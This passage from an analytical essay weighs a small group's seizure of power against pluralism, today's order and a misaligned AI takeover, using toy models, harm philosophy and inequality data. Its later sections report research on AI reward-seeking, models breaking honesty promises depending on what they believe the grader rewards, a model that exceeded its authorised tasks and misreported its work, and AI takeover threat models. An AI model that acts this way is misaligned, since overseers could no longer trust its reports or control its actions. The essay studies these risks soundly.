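The model uses the same N to calculate the chance of having an altruist and the chance of having a destroyer. The first depends on how many people have a say over resources, and the second on how many can use the most dangerous AI without anyone stopping them. These numbers can be very different. For example, citizens of a democracy with nuclear weapons can vote on how their country spends its money without being able to launch a missile.

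Governed pluralism is a pluralistic future in which common rules restrict the most dangerous capabilities. Under unrestricted spread, anyone who can afford such capabilities can use them freely. Suppose a million people share power over resources but leave the most dangerous AI to 12 custodians. With the table's rates and s = 1, the expected value is about 0.50, compared with 0.18 if all million have access to that AI. The custodians might seize power, which would make the future like the dozen's regime, worth 0.0012. Even at a 50% chance of this, governed pluralism is worth about 0.25. It does worse than unrestricted spread only if that chance is above about 63%.

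There are several ways to limit dangerous capabilities without a sole ruler. 80,000 Hours lists regulation, international coordination and technical work on controlling AI. It also suggests sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. Some measures reduce more than one danger. For example, audits of an AI system's goals could reveal both a hidden loyalty to its developer and goals that nobody intended. But government oversight that prevents a company from seizing power might make it easier for officials to do so.

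Concentrating power to prevent disaster could also cause one. As 80,000 Hours points out, a sole ruler might end great power war, but the struggle to become that ruler could make everyone more willing to take dangerous gambles. If people expect others to grab power, they may try to do so first. Suppose the dozen's regime would be worth 0.05 once established, but trying to establish it has a 20% chance of causing a war that kills everyone. The attempt is then worth at most 0.04.

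Governments can already restrict access to advanced AI. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It has since made models from the same line publicly available again. Herd takes the shutdown as a sign that governments will not let the most dangerous systems spread widely. If he is right, unrestricted spread should have little weight in expected pluralism, which weakens his own argument for a single ruler. But the order came with little explanation, which shows how easily control over access could become arbitrary.

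Governed pluralism, with its failures included, is therefore the fairer main comparison. Unrestricted spread would be a fair baseline on its own only if every way of limiting dangerous AI short of sole rule were bound to fail. Some of them might fail, so unrestricted spread still belongs in the average, weighted by its probability. Suppose governed pluralism is worth 0.12, counting the chance that custodians seize power, unrestricted spread is worth 0.01, and the dozen's regime is worth 0.05. The dozen's regime is then better than the average only if shared power has more than about a 64% chance of ending in unrestricted spread.

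## Measured against today's unequal distribution of power

The observer who called the dozen's regime a mixed result was comparing it with today's world. Newer data confirm what 80,000 Hours reports about poverty, elections and the size of the largest companies, but its claim that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP is now true only under some measures of GDP.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people living on less than $3 a day and 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity, on less than $8.30. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly assessment of the world's governments (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reports that 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments restrain the executive.

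Amazon has overtaken Walmart as the largest company by revenue, with $716.9 billion in 2025 according to Fortune. That is about 0.6% of the $118 trillion world GDP reported in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Even this overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. The United States earned about 26% of world GDP in 2025 at market exchange rates. After adjusting for price differences between countries, China has the largest share at 19.6% and the United States is second at 14.6%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

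Wealth is more unequal than income. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest tenth of people own three quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the entire poorest half.

### From a snapshot to a future

These figures describe one moment, and recent trends conflict, so it is unclear how the present would continue. The table combines figures from the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, the World Inequality Lab, and Nord and colleagues.

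| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | 2.3 billion (1990) | 811 million (2026) |
| Poorest half's share of world consumption | 7% (2000) | 12% (2025) |
| Wealth share of the richest 0.001% | almost 4% (1995) | over 6% (2025) |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% (2005) | 74% (2025) |

Over these periods, poverty has fallen and consumption has become more equal, but wealth and political power have become less equal. The fall in poverty may also be over. The rate has not changed since 2019, and the World Bank expects more extremely poor people in 2030 than now unless economic growth per person picks up. Mahler, an economist at the bank, warns that another 600 million people could fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if current trends continue.

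Extending such trends far into the future gives absurd results. V-Dem scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1, and the score for the average person has fallen by 30% since 2003, from 0.39 to about 0.27. A straight line through those two points reaches zero around 2075, but that is not a good reason to expect democracy to vanish then. Carrying today's order forward avoids this problem by holding the distribution of power roughly constant while wealth and technology change, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

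### Separating the technology from the regime

Consider a farmer who lives on $3 a day in an autocracy. The dozen take over and pay everyone $100 a day. Her income rises by $97 and she had no meaningful vote to lose, so compared with today the regime looks very good for her. But much of that money comes from AI, which would also have made the world richer if the dozen had never taken power. Her gain therefore has two parts:

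W_c − W_0 = (W_f − W_0) + (W_c − W_f)

- W_0 is her income today.
- W_f is her income if today's order carries forward with the same AI.
- W_c is her income under the dozen.

The first bracket is what the technology would have given her anyway, and the second is the effect of concentrating power. If she would have received $80 a day under today's distribution of power, the dozen deserve credit for $20 of the $97. If she would have received $150, their takeover costs her $50 a day, although she is far richer than before. If none of the new wealth would have reached her, they deserve credit for all $97.

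That last case is plausible. 80,000 Hours expects automation to shift income from workers to owners of capital by default, and the poorest half of the world own very little capital. They now receive just under 10% of world income, most of it from work. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, their share would fall to about 2%. They would still be better off on average once the world economy had grown more than fivefold, but if it grew a hundredfold, their income would rise only about twentyfold.

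Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. The World Inequality Lab reports that taxes and transfers already reduce income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and North America. But governments redistribute mainly within their own borders, and the farmer's country may own hardly any AI. About 1% of world GDP now flows from poorer to richer countries each year as net income on foreign investments and loans, roughly three times the development aid that goes the other way.

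For people in rich countries with working tax systems, then, most of the dozen's apparent advantage disappears when the baseline is today's order carried forward instead of today's level. For the farmer, the advantage might shrink only a little, because a generous ruler could reach her more easily than 200 governments that each owe her nothing. This is the strongest argument for the dozen on this baseline.

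### Who is harmed?

Philosophers disagree about what harm is, and their main accounts use different baselines, so whether someone who loses all political power is harmed may depend on the account. Take the farmer and a Danish nurse, who has a vote and a comfortable income. The dozen make both rich and give neither any say.

On the temporal account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before. The farmer ends up better off. The nurse loses her vote and gains money, so whether she is worse off overall depends on how much her vote contributed to her life. The usual objection is that preventing a future benefit can also be a harm. If a thief steals the only dose of a cure on its way to a man who has been ill since birth, the man is no worse off than he was before, but the thief has surely harmed him. The dozen might harm people in the same way, since most of what they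 could take from people lies in the future.

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event instead harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. For income, this comparison is the second bracket of the formula. The nurse would probably have become rich and kept her vote, so the dozen harm her. They harm the farmer only if she would have been better off under today's order.

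This account has trouble when someone else was ready to do the same thing. If a rival company would have seized power a day later and ruled in the same way, the nurse is hardly worse off because of the dozen, so on this account their takeover barely harms her. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, but Parfit argued that they harm him together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. By the same reasoning, the dozen and their rivals together harm the nurse. This changes the baseline from what would have happened without the dozen to what would have happened if nobody had seized power.

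A third kind of account compares what people get with what they are entitled to. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg argues that the sense of harm relevant to criminal law covers only setbacks to someone's interests that also wrong her. If everyone has a right to a say in how the world is run, the dozen wrong both women, however rich they make them. The farmer's own government had already denied her that right, but this doesn't excuse the dozen. Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969) describes a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Similarly, payments to a farmer who was never allowed to vote improve on what she had, but fall short of what she is owed if she has a right to a say.

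The standard objection is that such an account presupposes the answer to the moral question, because we have to know what people are entitled to before we can say whether the dozen harm them. People who value democracy only for its effects will deny that the nurse had a separate right to it. The account explains why someone might condemn a regime that enriches everybody, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects that right.

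Comparing with today's distribution of power works best for people alive at the takeover. As in Greaves's road-crossing example, a takeover would soon change which children are born, and after a few generations almost everyone living under the dozen would not have existed without it. These people have no earlier condition to compare with, and no alternative life in which they would have been freer. An estimate of lost value avoids this difficulty because it compares whole futures, which may contain different people. But it measures how much better the world could have been, which is different from how much worse the regime made anyone's life.

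### How much pluralism is there to lose?

A critic can argue that if governments and owners of capital would decide most of the future anyway, the dozen take away much less shared power than a comparison with ideal pluralism suggests.

One way to see this is to calculate how many countries of equal size would be as concentrated as the real world:

effective number of countries = 1 / (s_1² + s_2² + s_3² + …)

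The effective number of countries is 1/Σs², where each s is one country's share of world GDP. Ten equal countries give 10, and one country that earns everything gives 1. The IMF's shares, adjusted for price differences between countries, give about 13, although the world has nearly 200 countries. If economic weight were the same as power, and each government acted as a single person, today's order would have scarcely more independent power holders than the dozen, and in the model of altruists and rivals a thirteenth holder adds almost no value.

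But the answer is very different if wealthy individuals decide. The richest 0.001% includes almost 60,000 people. If each were drawn independently from humanity, their rule would have an expected value of almost 0.50 in the same model, with one altruist and one rival in every 10,000 people. That is about the same as if all eight billion people shared power. So in that model, extreme inequality need not destroy much of the value of shared power, as long as tens of thousands of people hold power separately. In reality, the very rich resemble one another more than random strangers do, and few of them control a government or an AI company.

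Neither calculation describes today's order well. Presidents answer to parties, courts and generals, and owners of capital have to obey laws that other people write, although money buys influence over those laws. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth of citizens give most of the money donated to politics, according to the World Inequality Lab. The critic is right that a good part of the shortfall from ideal pluralism already exists, and nobody should blame the dozen for it, but the step from here to total control could still be large.

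### What still limits the powerful

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, sorts the remaining limits on power into three groups. The first is the formal checks of law and elections. The second is that capital, armed force and the ability to earn money are spread among enough people that other powerful actors can resist whoever goes too far. The third is that people can get information, and the truth often persuades them better than lies. Losing one check makes the others easier to remove. For example, a president who controls the news will find it easier to cancel an election.

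Several of these checks exist because those in power need other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. 80,000 Hours points out that anyone who organises so many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because they then work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

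Soldiers are a check on power because coup plotters depend on what thousands of other armed people choose to do. Only 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, but such small groups win when the rest of the army stays out. Mature democracies almost never have coups. With an army of AI systems loyal to them, the dozen would no longer depend on the choices of other armed people.

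Present regimes can also end. Nord and colleagues find that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. That figure excludes autocracies that never begin, and only 18 countries are now becoming more democratic, while 44 are becoming less so. Still, today's rulers die, face foreign rivals, and depend on workers who can stop the economy by striking. The dozen could escape all these limits if AI did the work and the fighting, preserved their values after they died, and left no rival state.

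AI may also weaken these checks without the dozen, and a critic could argue that today's order will therefore soon resemble their regime. This baseline sets that serious prediction aside because it concerns how likely power is to become concentrated. Keeping power as widely held as it is now might require new checks to replace rulers' dependence on workers and soldiers. If the baseline includes the loss of the old checks, concentrated power appears to destroy little, as it did when people already expected the takeover.

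### Would slight generosity be enough?

Some defenders of the dozen reply that ordinary people won't need checks on power, because looking after them will cost almost nothing. In the discussion of *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one commenter suggests that a somewhat altruistic owner of AI might save everyone else by giving up as little as a millionth of their wealth. Herd's view that slight goodwill would be enough rests on the same idea.

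The cost is easy to estimate. If N people each receive w a year from an economy that produces Y, they take up a share:

s = N × w / Y

Giving eight billion people $100,000 a year each would cost $800 trillion, nearly seven times what the world now produces. If the economy grew a thousandfold, the same payments would take about 0.7% of output. For them to take only a millionth, the economy would have to grow almost seven-millionfold. That might be possible for a civilisation that spreads through space, but people would have to survive until then, which would require the ruler to be more than slightly generous in the early years.

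Giving all 811 million extremely poor people the full $3 a day would cost about $890 billion a year, or roughly 0.75% of world GDP. The world has not done it, which shows that a low cost alone does not make people pay. Someone who would rely on a generous ruler can answer that nobody decides for the whole world today, so every government can wait for the others, and that war and bad administration make it hard to deliver help. A single ruler would have neither excuse, so this failure counts more against relying on the goodwill of many separate decision-makers than against relying on one generous person.

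Another commenter offers Norway as a hopeful example because it grew rich from oil without becoming notably more authoritarian. This commenter expects that if oil came to supply 95% of Norway's GDP, even the poorest tenth of Norwegians would live better than the richest tenth in any major Western country do now. But Norway is a single case, and its oil income is far below 95% of GDP. It was also a democracy before it found the oil, so its citizens could vote for a share. The example supports the view that people who keep political power can do well when nobody needs their labour, but it provides little evidence about people who have lost that power.

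The ruler's generosity also has to last. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that he or his successors permanently stop paying, the chance that they are still paying is about 37% after 1,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 10,000 years. The ruler could have his AI enforce the payments for ever, but nobody could make him do so. One sceptic in the discussion imagines a slow decline in which the rulers never decide to hurt anyone, but the payments buy a little less each year as resources go to projects the rulers consider worthier. People lose hope and have fewer children. The kinder rulers offer everyone else artificial bliss, and those who refuse it find ordinary life harder to afford.

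Having several rulers helps only if the generous ones can reach everybody. One kind ruler among the dozen might be able to pay for all eight billion people, but the other eleven would have to let their subjects accept the money or leave. The same sceptics doubt that every poor person would have a kind ruler, and expect callousness to outweigh altruism when the victims belong to a distant group. Rulers who cared slightly about welfare could also disagree about what welfare is, and the people they helped could not correct them.

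Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only the people whom the ruler chooses to support. It doesn't show that animals or digital minds would be protected, or that anyone would have the say that some philosophers think people are owed. If the economy grows a thousandfold and good lives for everyone on Earth take 0.7% of what it produces, the ruler still decides alone what to do with the other 99.3%. On a linear view of value, nearly all of the future's value depends on that decision.

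## Measured against a takeover by misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that seized control would also decide alone what to do with nearly everything, and it might not set aside even 0.7% for people. The third observer calls the dozen's regime a rescue because he compares it with this outcome. Suppose their regime is worth 0.05 and a misaligned takeover 0.001. The dozen then add 0.049, although the same regime loses value against both expected and ideal pluralism. Almost any ruler looks good against a baseline so close to zero, since even a regime worth 0.002 would double the value of the future.

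If a misaligned AI would instead produce a future worth 0.08, the dozen destroy value on this baseline too. So whether they add or destroy value depends on how bad an AI takeover would be, as well as how likely it was.

### Davidson's argument

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson first compares AI systems with a randomly chosen human, and he expects the AI systems to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people often learn the same lesson from experience. AI developers, by contrast, can choose what they reward, and they can monitor a model's behaviour throughout training and, to some extent, its thinking. They also work hard to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Davidson found the models of early 2025 humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind.

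But the right comparison, and Davidson's central step, is between the humans and the AIs that would actually seize power, rather than between the average human and the average AI. An AI that takes over is probably one whose developers' methods failed, and a human who takes over is probably more ruthless than most.

Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the order. Put values on a scale where higher is better by human standards, and suppose that human values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. AI values have a mean of 1, so they are better on average, but a standard deviation of 2, because people know much less about what future AI systems will care about. Now suppose that only those with values below −1 seize power. That cutoff is one standard deviation below the mean for both groups, so it picks out the worst 16% of each. The average member of that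 tail is 1.525 standard deviations below the group's mean:

humans who seize power: 0 − 1.525 × 1 ≈ −1.5

AIs that seize power: 1 − 1.525 × 2 ≈ −2.05

The AIs are better than the humans on average, but they vary more, so the worst of them are worse than the worst humans. As a result, the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do.

But Davidson then argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on restraint, a drive to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. It depends much less on long-term goals, since even someone with admirable goals could achieve more of them by ruling the world. In an AI, restraint includes corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it corrigible. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI lacked restraint, but only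 moderate evidence that it had bad values.

If the least restrained 16% of each group take over, and restraint and values are jointly normal, then:

average values of those who seize power = μ − 1.525 × r × σ

- μ is the group's average values.
- σ is the standard deviation of its values.
- r is the correlation between restraint and values.

If the correlation is 0.5 among AIs and 1 among humans, the AIs that take over average about −0.5 and the humans who do average −1.5, so the order flips. About 39% of these AIs would have better values than the average human, while none of the human usurpers would.

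The table shows how easily the order can change again.

| Assumption | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Bad values lead to takeover | −1.5 | −2.05 |
| Lack of restraint leads to takeover (r = 1 for humans, 0.5 for AIs) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The same, but r = 0.9 for AIs | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| The same, with r = 0.5 for AIs, but AIs are no better than humans on average | −1.5 | −1.5 |

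A correlation of 1 among humans is extreme, though Davidson expects a strong link because he thinks people who seize power are likely to be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). If the human correlation were below about 0.34, the human usurpers would do better than the AIs in the second row.

These averages also don't correspond to values on the 0 to 1 scale. An AI at −2 and an AI at −4 might both fill the galaxies with something worthless, which would make both futures worth 0. A human at −4 might be a sadist, whose future could be worth far less than 0.

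### Cruelty, alien goals and competence

Sadism is one of Davidson's main reasons for fearing human rulers. People sometimes hurt others for pleasure or revenge, and an AI with strange goals would have no such motive. In the LessWrong comments on the Forethought essay, one reader adds many other human reasons for causing suffering, including envy, dogma, tradition and the wish to keep others in their place. Few of the goals an AI might have would give it any of these reasons.

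A small chance of cruelty can decide the comparison. In the earlier example based on Herd's odds, a 5% chance of a horrible future put a ruler's expected value slightly below zero when good futures were worth 0.05, so even a misaligned AI worth 0.001 would be better. But an AI that was merely indifferent to suffering might also create vast numbers of workers that suffer, if that were an efficient way to get work done.

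Davidson also considers competence very important. Human rulers could make disastrous mistakes when they face threats or make commitments they cannot take back, while an AI able to seize the world would probably be too capable to make such mistakes. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. The dozen would have superintelligent advisers, so for them this point depends on whether they would listen.

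The commenters disagree more about alien goals. Davidson thinks that the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AI systems both learn, so an AI would probably pursue something that people could recognise and broadly approve of. One commenter replies that neural networks often learn goals different from the intended ones, such as detecting rulers instead of tumours in medical images. Another reader points out that humans can still understand the goal of detecting rulers. The commenter agrees, and admits to having only an intuition that more complex systems would have stranger goals. However, Davidson's argument requires goals that people would broadly approve of as well as understand. Making paperclips is an easy goal to understand, but most people would see almost no value in a universe full of them.

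The same commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, because human rulers would have a reason to keep other people alive. Once people are fed and safe, most of what they want involves others, whether they want love or want everyone to cower. Another commenter doubts that this would protect anyone, because a dictator could replace his subjects with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. It is also not obvious that surviving only to cower would be much better than extinction. The first commenter answers that a terrible society might still improve one day, which extinction rules out. That chance would be small under the dozen, whose power is lasting by definition, but not zero.

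Another reply is that power-hungry people may treat those around them terribly, but few have strong preferences about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well under a human ruler. A critic answers that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live. A ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows might also send out probes to turn all reachable matter into fuel. In the trade model's terms, this disagreement is about whether the dozen would be easygoers or rivals.

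One commenter recalled that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. After reading Davidson's arguments, the commenter shared that view, though with significant uncertainty. Evhub, another LessWrong user, thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. In evhub's view, an AI that took over would probably have kept much of what its developers taught it if alignment is easy, but Davidson's conclusion is wrong if alignment is hard. Evhub expected that training AI mainly on whether it achieves results would make the hard case more likely.

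### What an AI-run future might be worth

An AI with goals its makers never intended could still create something good. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed when this might happen in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis of the essay, Christiano separates two easily confused questions, whether an AI can suffer and so deserves moral concern, and whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. It might be terrible to let an AI run the universe even if it deserves kind treatment.

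Christiano thinks people who would welcome any AI successor picture AI systems as humanity's children. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit.

Christiano also describes a way to find a good successor, at least in principle. People could simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own, watch how its members behaved, and hand over the real world to them only if they seemed nice. Being nice would include being willing to do the same for a civilisation they had simulated themselves. If many civilisations followed this policy, each would have a reason to cooperate. He still prefers aligned AI, because it gives people more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He regards a good but unaligned successor as a plausible Plan B.

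A misaligned takeover would happen without any such test, so its expected value is an average over good successors, automated PepsiCos and everything in between. That average could be well above 0 even if most of these futures were worthless. If there were a 10% chance of a successor that achieves 0.50, and every other outcome were worthless, the expected value would be 0.05, the same as for the dozen's regime.

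Matthew Barnett goes further in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He argues that unaligned AI is not clearly worse than aligned AI for a total utilitarian, who values wellbeing equally in humans and AI systems. An AI that wants paperclips might feel real satisfaction when it makes one, much as a person might when buying a luxury watch. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare, since humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor lived over 500 million years ago, probably evolved it separately. He also expects AI systems to absorb many human ideas about value because they learn from human writing.

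In the other half of his argument, Barnett expects humans with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. He notes that few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and that many would rather leave nature alone. In both cases, most of the wellbeing in the universe would be a by-product of other goals.

On a linear view, by-products are probably worth very little compared with what a system designed for wellbeing could produce. This lowers the value of both Barnett's AI civilisation and the dozen's regime. If the dozen care mainly about their own estates and the AI mainly about paperclips, each future might be worth 0.01, and the dozen would have saved no value on the 0 to 1 scale.

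The dozen might still have saved eight billion lives. That is very little value on a linear scale that covers whole galaxies, but it matters enormously to the people concerned, and Barnett agrees that alignment is much more clearly valuable for their sake. Someone who puts great weight on people alive today therefore has a much better case for calling the dozen's regime a rescue.

AI rule could also begin without a takeover. Another essay from Forethought argues that handing the future to AI systems that pursue the good would only have to turn out better than the alternative, which is likely to be far from ideal by default. In one version, these systems would pursue the good in distant regions of space, a division much like the trade over the Milky Way. AI systems built for this purpose would not be misaligned, so the good they might do should not raise anyone's estimate of how good a misaligned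 takeover would be.

### Are current models kind?

In the second row of the table, the AIs that take over score one point higher than the humans, the same as their average lead before anyone seizes power. That lead is based on Davidson's impression of the models of early 2025. He warned that it might not last, because future models would get much more of their training from tasks such as programming, where software checks the result. Such training rewards steady progress and efficiency, which make an AI productive without making it kind. He thought such AIs might waste large parts of the future if they took over, but would still create a lot of value.

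Several commenters thought that even the models of the time only pretended to be kind. One compared Claude, Anthropic's model, to an alien who has learned that people will kill it unless it is nice. Another asked whether there was any evidence that Claude would change its behaviour if someone tricked it into thinking it had taken over the world. A third argued that training could not settle whether the kindness was real, because a sufficiently clever AI would earn high rewards whatever its goals.

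In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in which they changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores answers in training. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

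The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An earlier snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

So the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. An AI that had taken over would have no grader, or would control the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested, and safety training might have changed the results. But they review signs of similar behaviour in other companies' models. In Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though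 neither it nor the prompt mentioned grading.

Reward-seeking could also raise the correlation between restraint and values. If a model accepts correction and acts kindly because both score well, it may stop doing both when people lose the power to score it. The third row of the table covers this case, in which the AIs that take over are worse than the humans.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had hoped the model would be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had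 done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Staying within authorised tasks is a form of restraint, while honest reporting is closer to what Davidson meant by good values. Both got worse in the same model, which is weak evidence that they fail together. The decision also shows that developers catch some bad models before release. That makes a takeover less likely, but it also means an AI that did take over would probably have been good at hiding its faults.

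This evidence makes it hard to assume that the AIs would be better on average. It does not show that they would be worse than the humans who seize power, since many ambitious people also break promises to get a job done, and none of these tests found signs of sadism. A usurper's AI could have the same faults, and if the dozen's systems exceed their authority and misreport what they have done, the dozen may not stay in charge for long.

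### When an AI takeover is the right baseline

Even if a misaligned takeover would be worthless, the dozen deserve credit only for the takeovers they prevent. Suppose that without them there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover, worth 0.005, and an 80% chance of a pluralistic future, worth 0.10. If the dozen seize power, the chance of an AI takeover falls to 15%, and there is an 85% chance that their regime lasts, worth 0.05.

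expected value without the dozen = 0.20 × 0.005 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.081

expected value with the dozen = 0.15 × 0.005 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.043

The dozen rule in 85 of every 100 worlds. In five of those they prevent an AI takeover, and in the other 80 they replace a pluralistic future. AI systems take over in the remaining 15 worlds anyway. Comparing the dozen's rule only with an AI takeover gives a gain of 0.045, but their seizure of power actually causes a loss of about 0.038. The third observer's baseline is right only if an AI takeover was practically certain without the dozen. If a takeover was only possible, the baseline should be an average that includes it, and the break-even point depends on how likely a takeover was and how much the dozen reduce that likelihood.

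The dozen might not reduce the chance of an AI takeover at all. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would, on balance, help or harm efforts to manage other AI risks, partly because the struggle for power could make everyone more reckless. If the dozen's bid for power raised the chance of a takeover from 20% to 25%, the loss in the example would grow to about 0.042.

There is also reason to expect the dozen to prevent few takeovers, since they can keep power only if their AI systems obey them. If alignment is hard, those systems may well turn on them, and 80,000 Hours points out that this fear could deter people from attempting a power grab. If alignment is easy, the dozen could stay in control, but an AI takeover would have been less likely without them anyway, and perhaps less bad. The dozen would do the most good if they could align their own AI while careless rivals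 could not. That could happen if they had much better safety methods and would not share them.

80,000 Hours considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that people would take power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI and rule by a small group seemed the lesser evil. Such people would have more restraint than the usurpers in Davidson's argument, and probably better values. But anyone who wanted to rule the world could give the same reason. One test of sincerity would be whether they offered their safety methods to their rivals before trying to take control.

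## One case worked through with every baseline

The value the dozen add or destroy depends on what would have happened without them, however sincere they are. Suppose their regime is worth 0.02, averaged over its kind, careless and cruel versions. Ideal pluralism is worth 0.90, expected pluralism 0.08, a continuation of today's order 0.05 and a misaligned takeover 0.001. These numbers are invented, though 0.08 falls within MacAskill's estimate of 5 to 10% for futures in which humanity survives. They fit a linear view of value, on which most futures fall far short of the best.

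| Baseline | Value of baseline | Absolute change under the dozen | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal pluralism | 0.90 | loss of 0.88 | loss of 98% |
| Expected pluralism | 0.08 | loss of 0.06 | loss of 75% |
| Today's order carried forward | 0.05 | loss of 0.03 | loss of 60% |
| Misaligned takeover | 0.001 | gain of 0.019 | twentyfold increase |

The regime is the same in every row. The absolute loss is nearly fifteen times larger in the first row than in the second, so a funder who used the first row to decide how much to spend on preventing the takeover would overvalue the work by that factor. Someone who reports only percentages might hardly notice this difference between the two kinds of pluralism, since 98% and 75% both sound disastrous. The twentyfold increase in the last row is misleading in the opposite direction, because in absolute terms it is smaller than the loss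 compared with today's order.

### A mixed baseline

Nobody knows which future the dozen would replace, so the fairest baseline is an average. Suppose that without them, expected pluralism has a 50% chance, today's order carried forward 30%, and a misaligned takeover 20%:

mixed baseline = 0.50 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.055

The dozen's regime then destroys about 0.035, or 64% of the baseline, even with full credit for preventing every AI takeover.

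Ideal pluralism has no separate weight because expected pluralism already includes it. If there is a 5% chance that shared power leads to a future worth 0.90, that chance contributes 0.045 of the 0.08, and a separate entry would count it twice. A misaligned takeover needs its own weight because MacAskill's estimate covers only futures without one.

Any exact set of weights is hard to defend, but less so than putting all the weight on a single row. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, Lovre criticises a common story on LessWrong in which the future is either extinction or near-utopia, depending on whether someone solves alignment in time. Lovre expects something more like the present, with many stakeholders who compromise, and therefore spreads probability across the whole range of value. This is one person's forecast and isn't based on a model, but it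 is a reason to give today's order some weight.

Today's order may also get worse without the dozen. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress were rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. If we move ten percentage points from expected pluralism to a world of national autocracies worth 0.03, the mixed baseline falls to 0.050, and the dozen still destroy 60% of it.

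The value of pluralism matters more than this adjustment. Pluralism accounts for almost three quarters of the mixed baseline, so if expected pluralism is worth 0.03 rather than 0.08, the baseline drops to 0.030 and the loss drops to about a third.

### How much takeover risk would justify the dozen?

A defender of the dozen could accept every value in the table and argue that a misaligned takeover was much more likely than 20%. To find out how likely it would have to be, suppose that the only alternatives are pluralism, worth P, and a misaligned takeover, worth M. The takeover has probability t. Suppose also that the dozen's regime, worth C, removes all of that risk. The two sides are equal when:

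(1 − t) × P + t × M = C

Solving for t gives:

break-even risk = (P − C) / (P − M)

With P at 0.08, the break-even risk is 0.06 / 0.079, or about 76%. Below that, the dozen make the future worse on average. If pluralism is worth only 0.03, the break-even risk is about 34%. The table below adds a more cautious case, in which the dozen halve the risk of a takeover rather than removing it.

| Value of pluralism | Break-even risk if the dozen remove all takeover risk | Break-even risk if they halve it |
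|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.08 | 76% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 76% |
| 0.03 | 34% | 51% |

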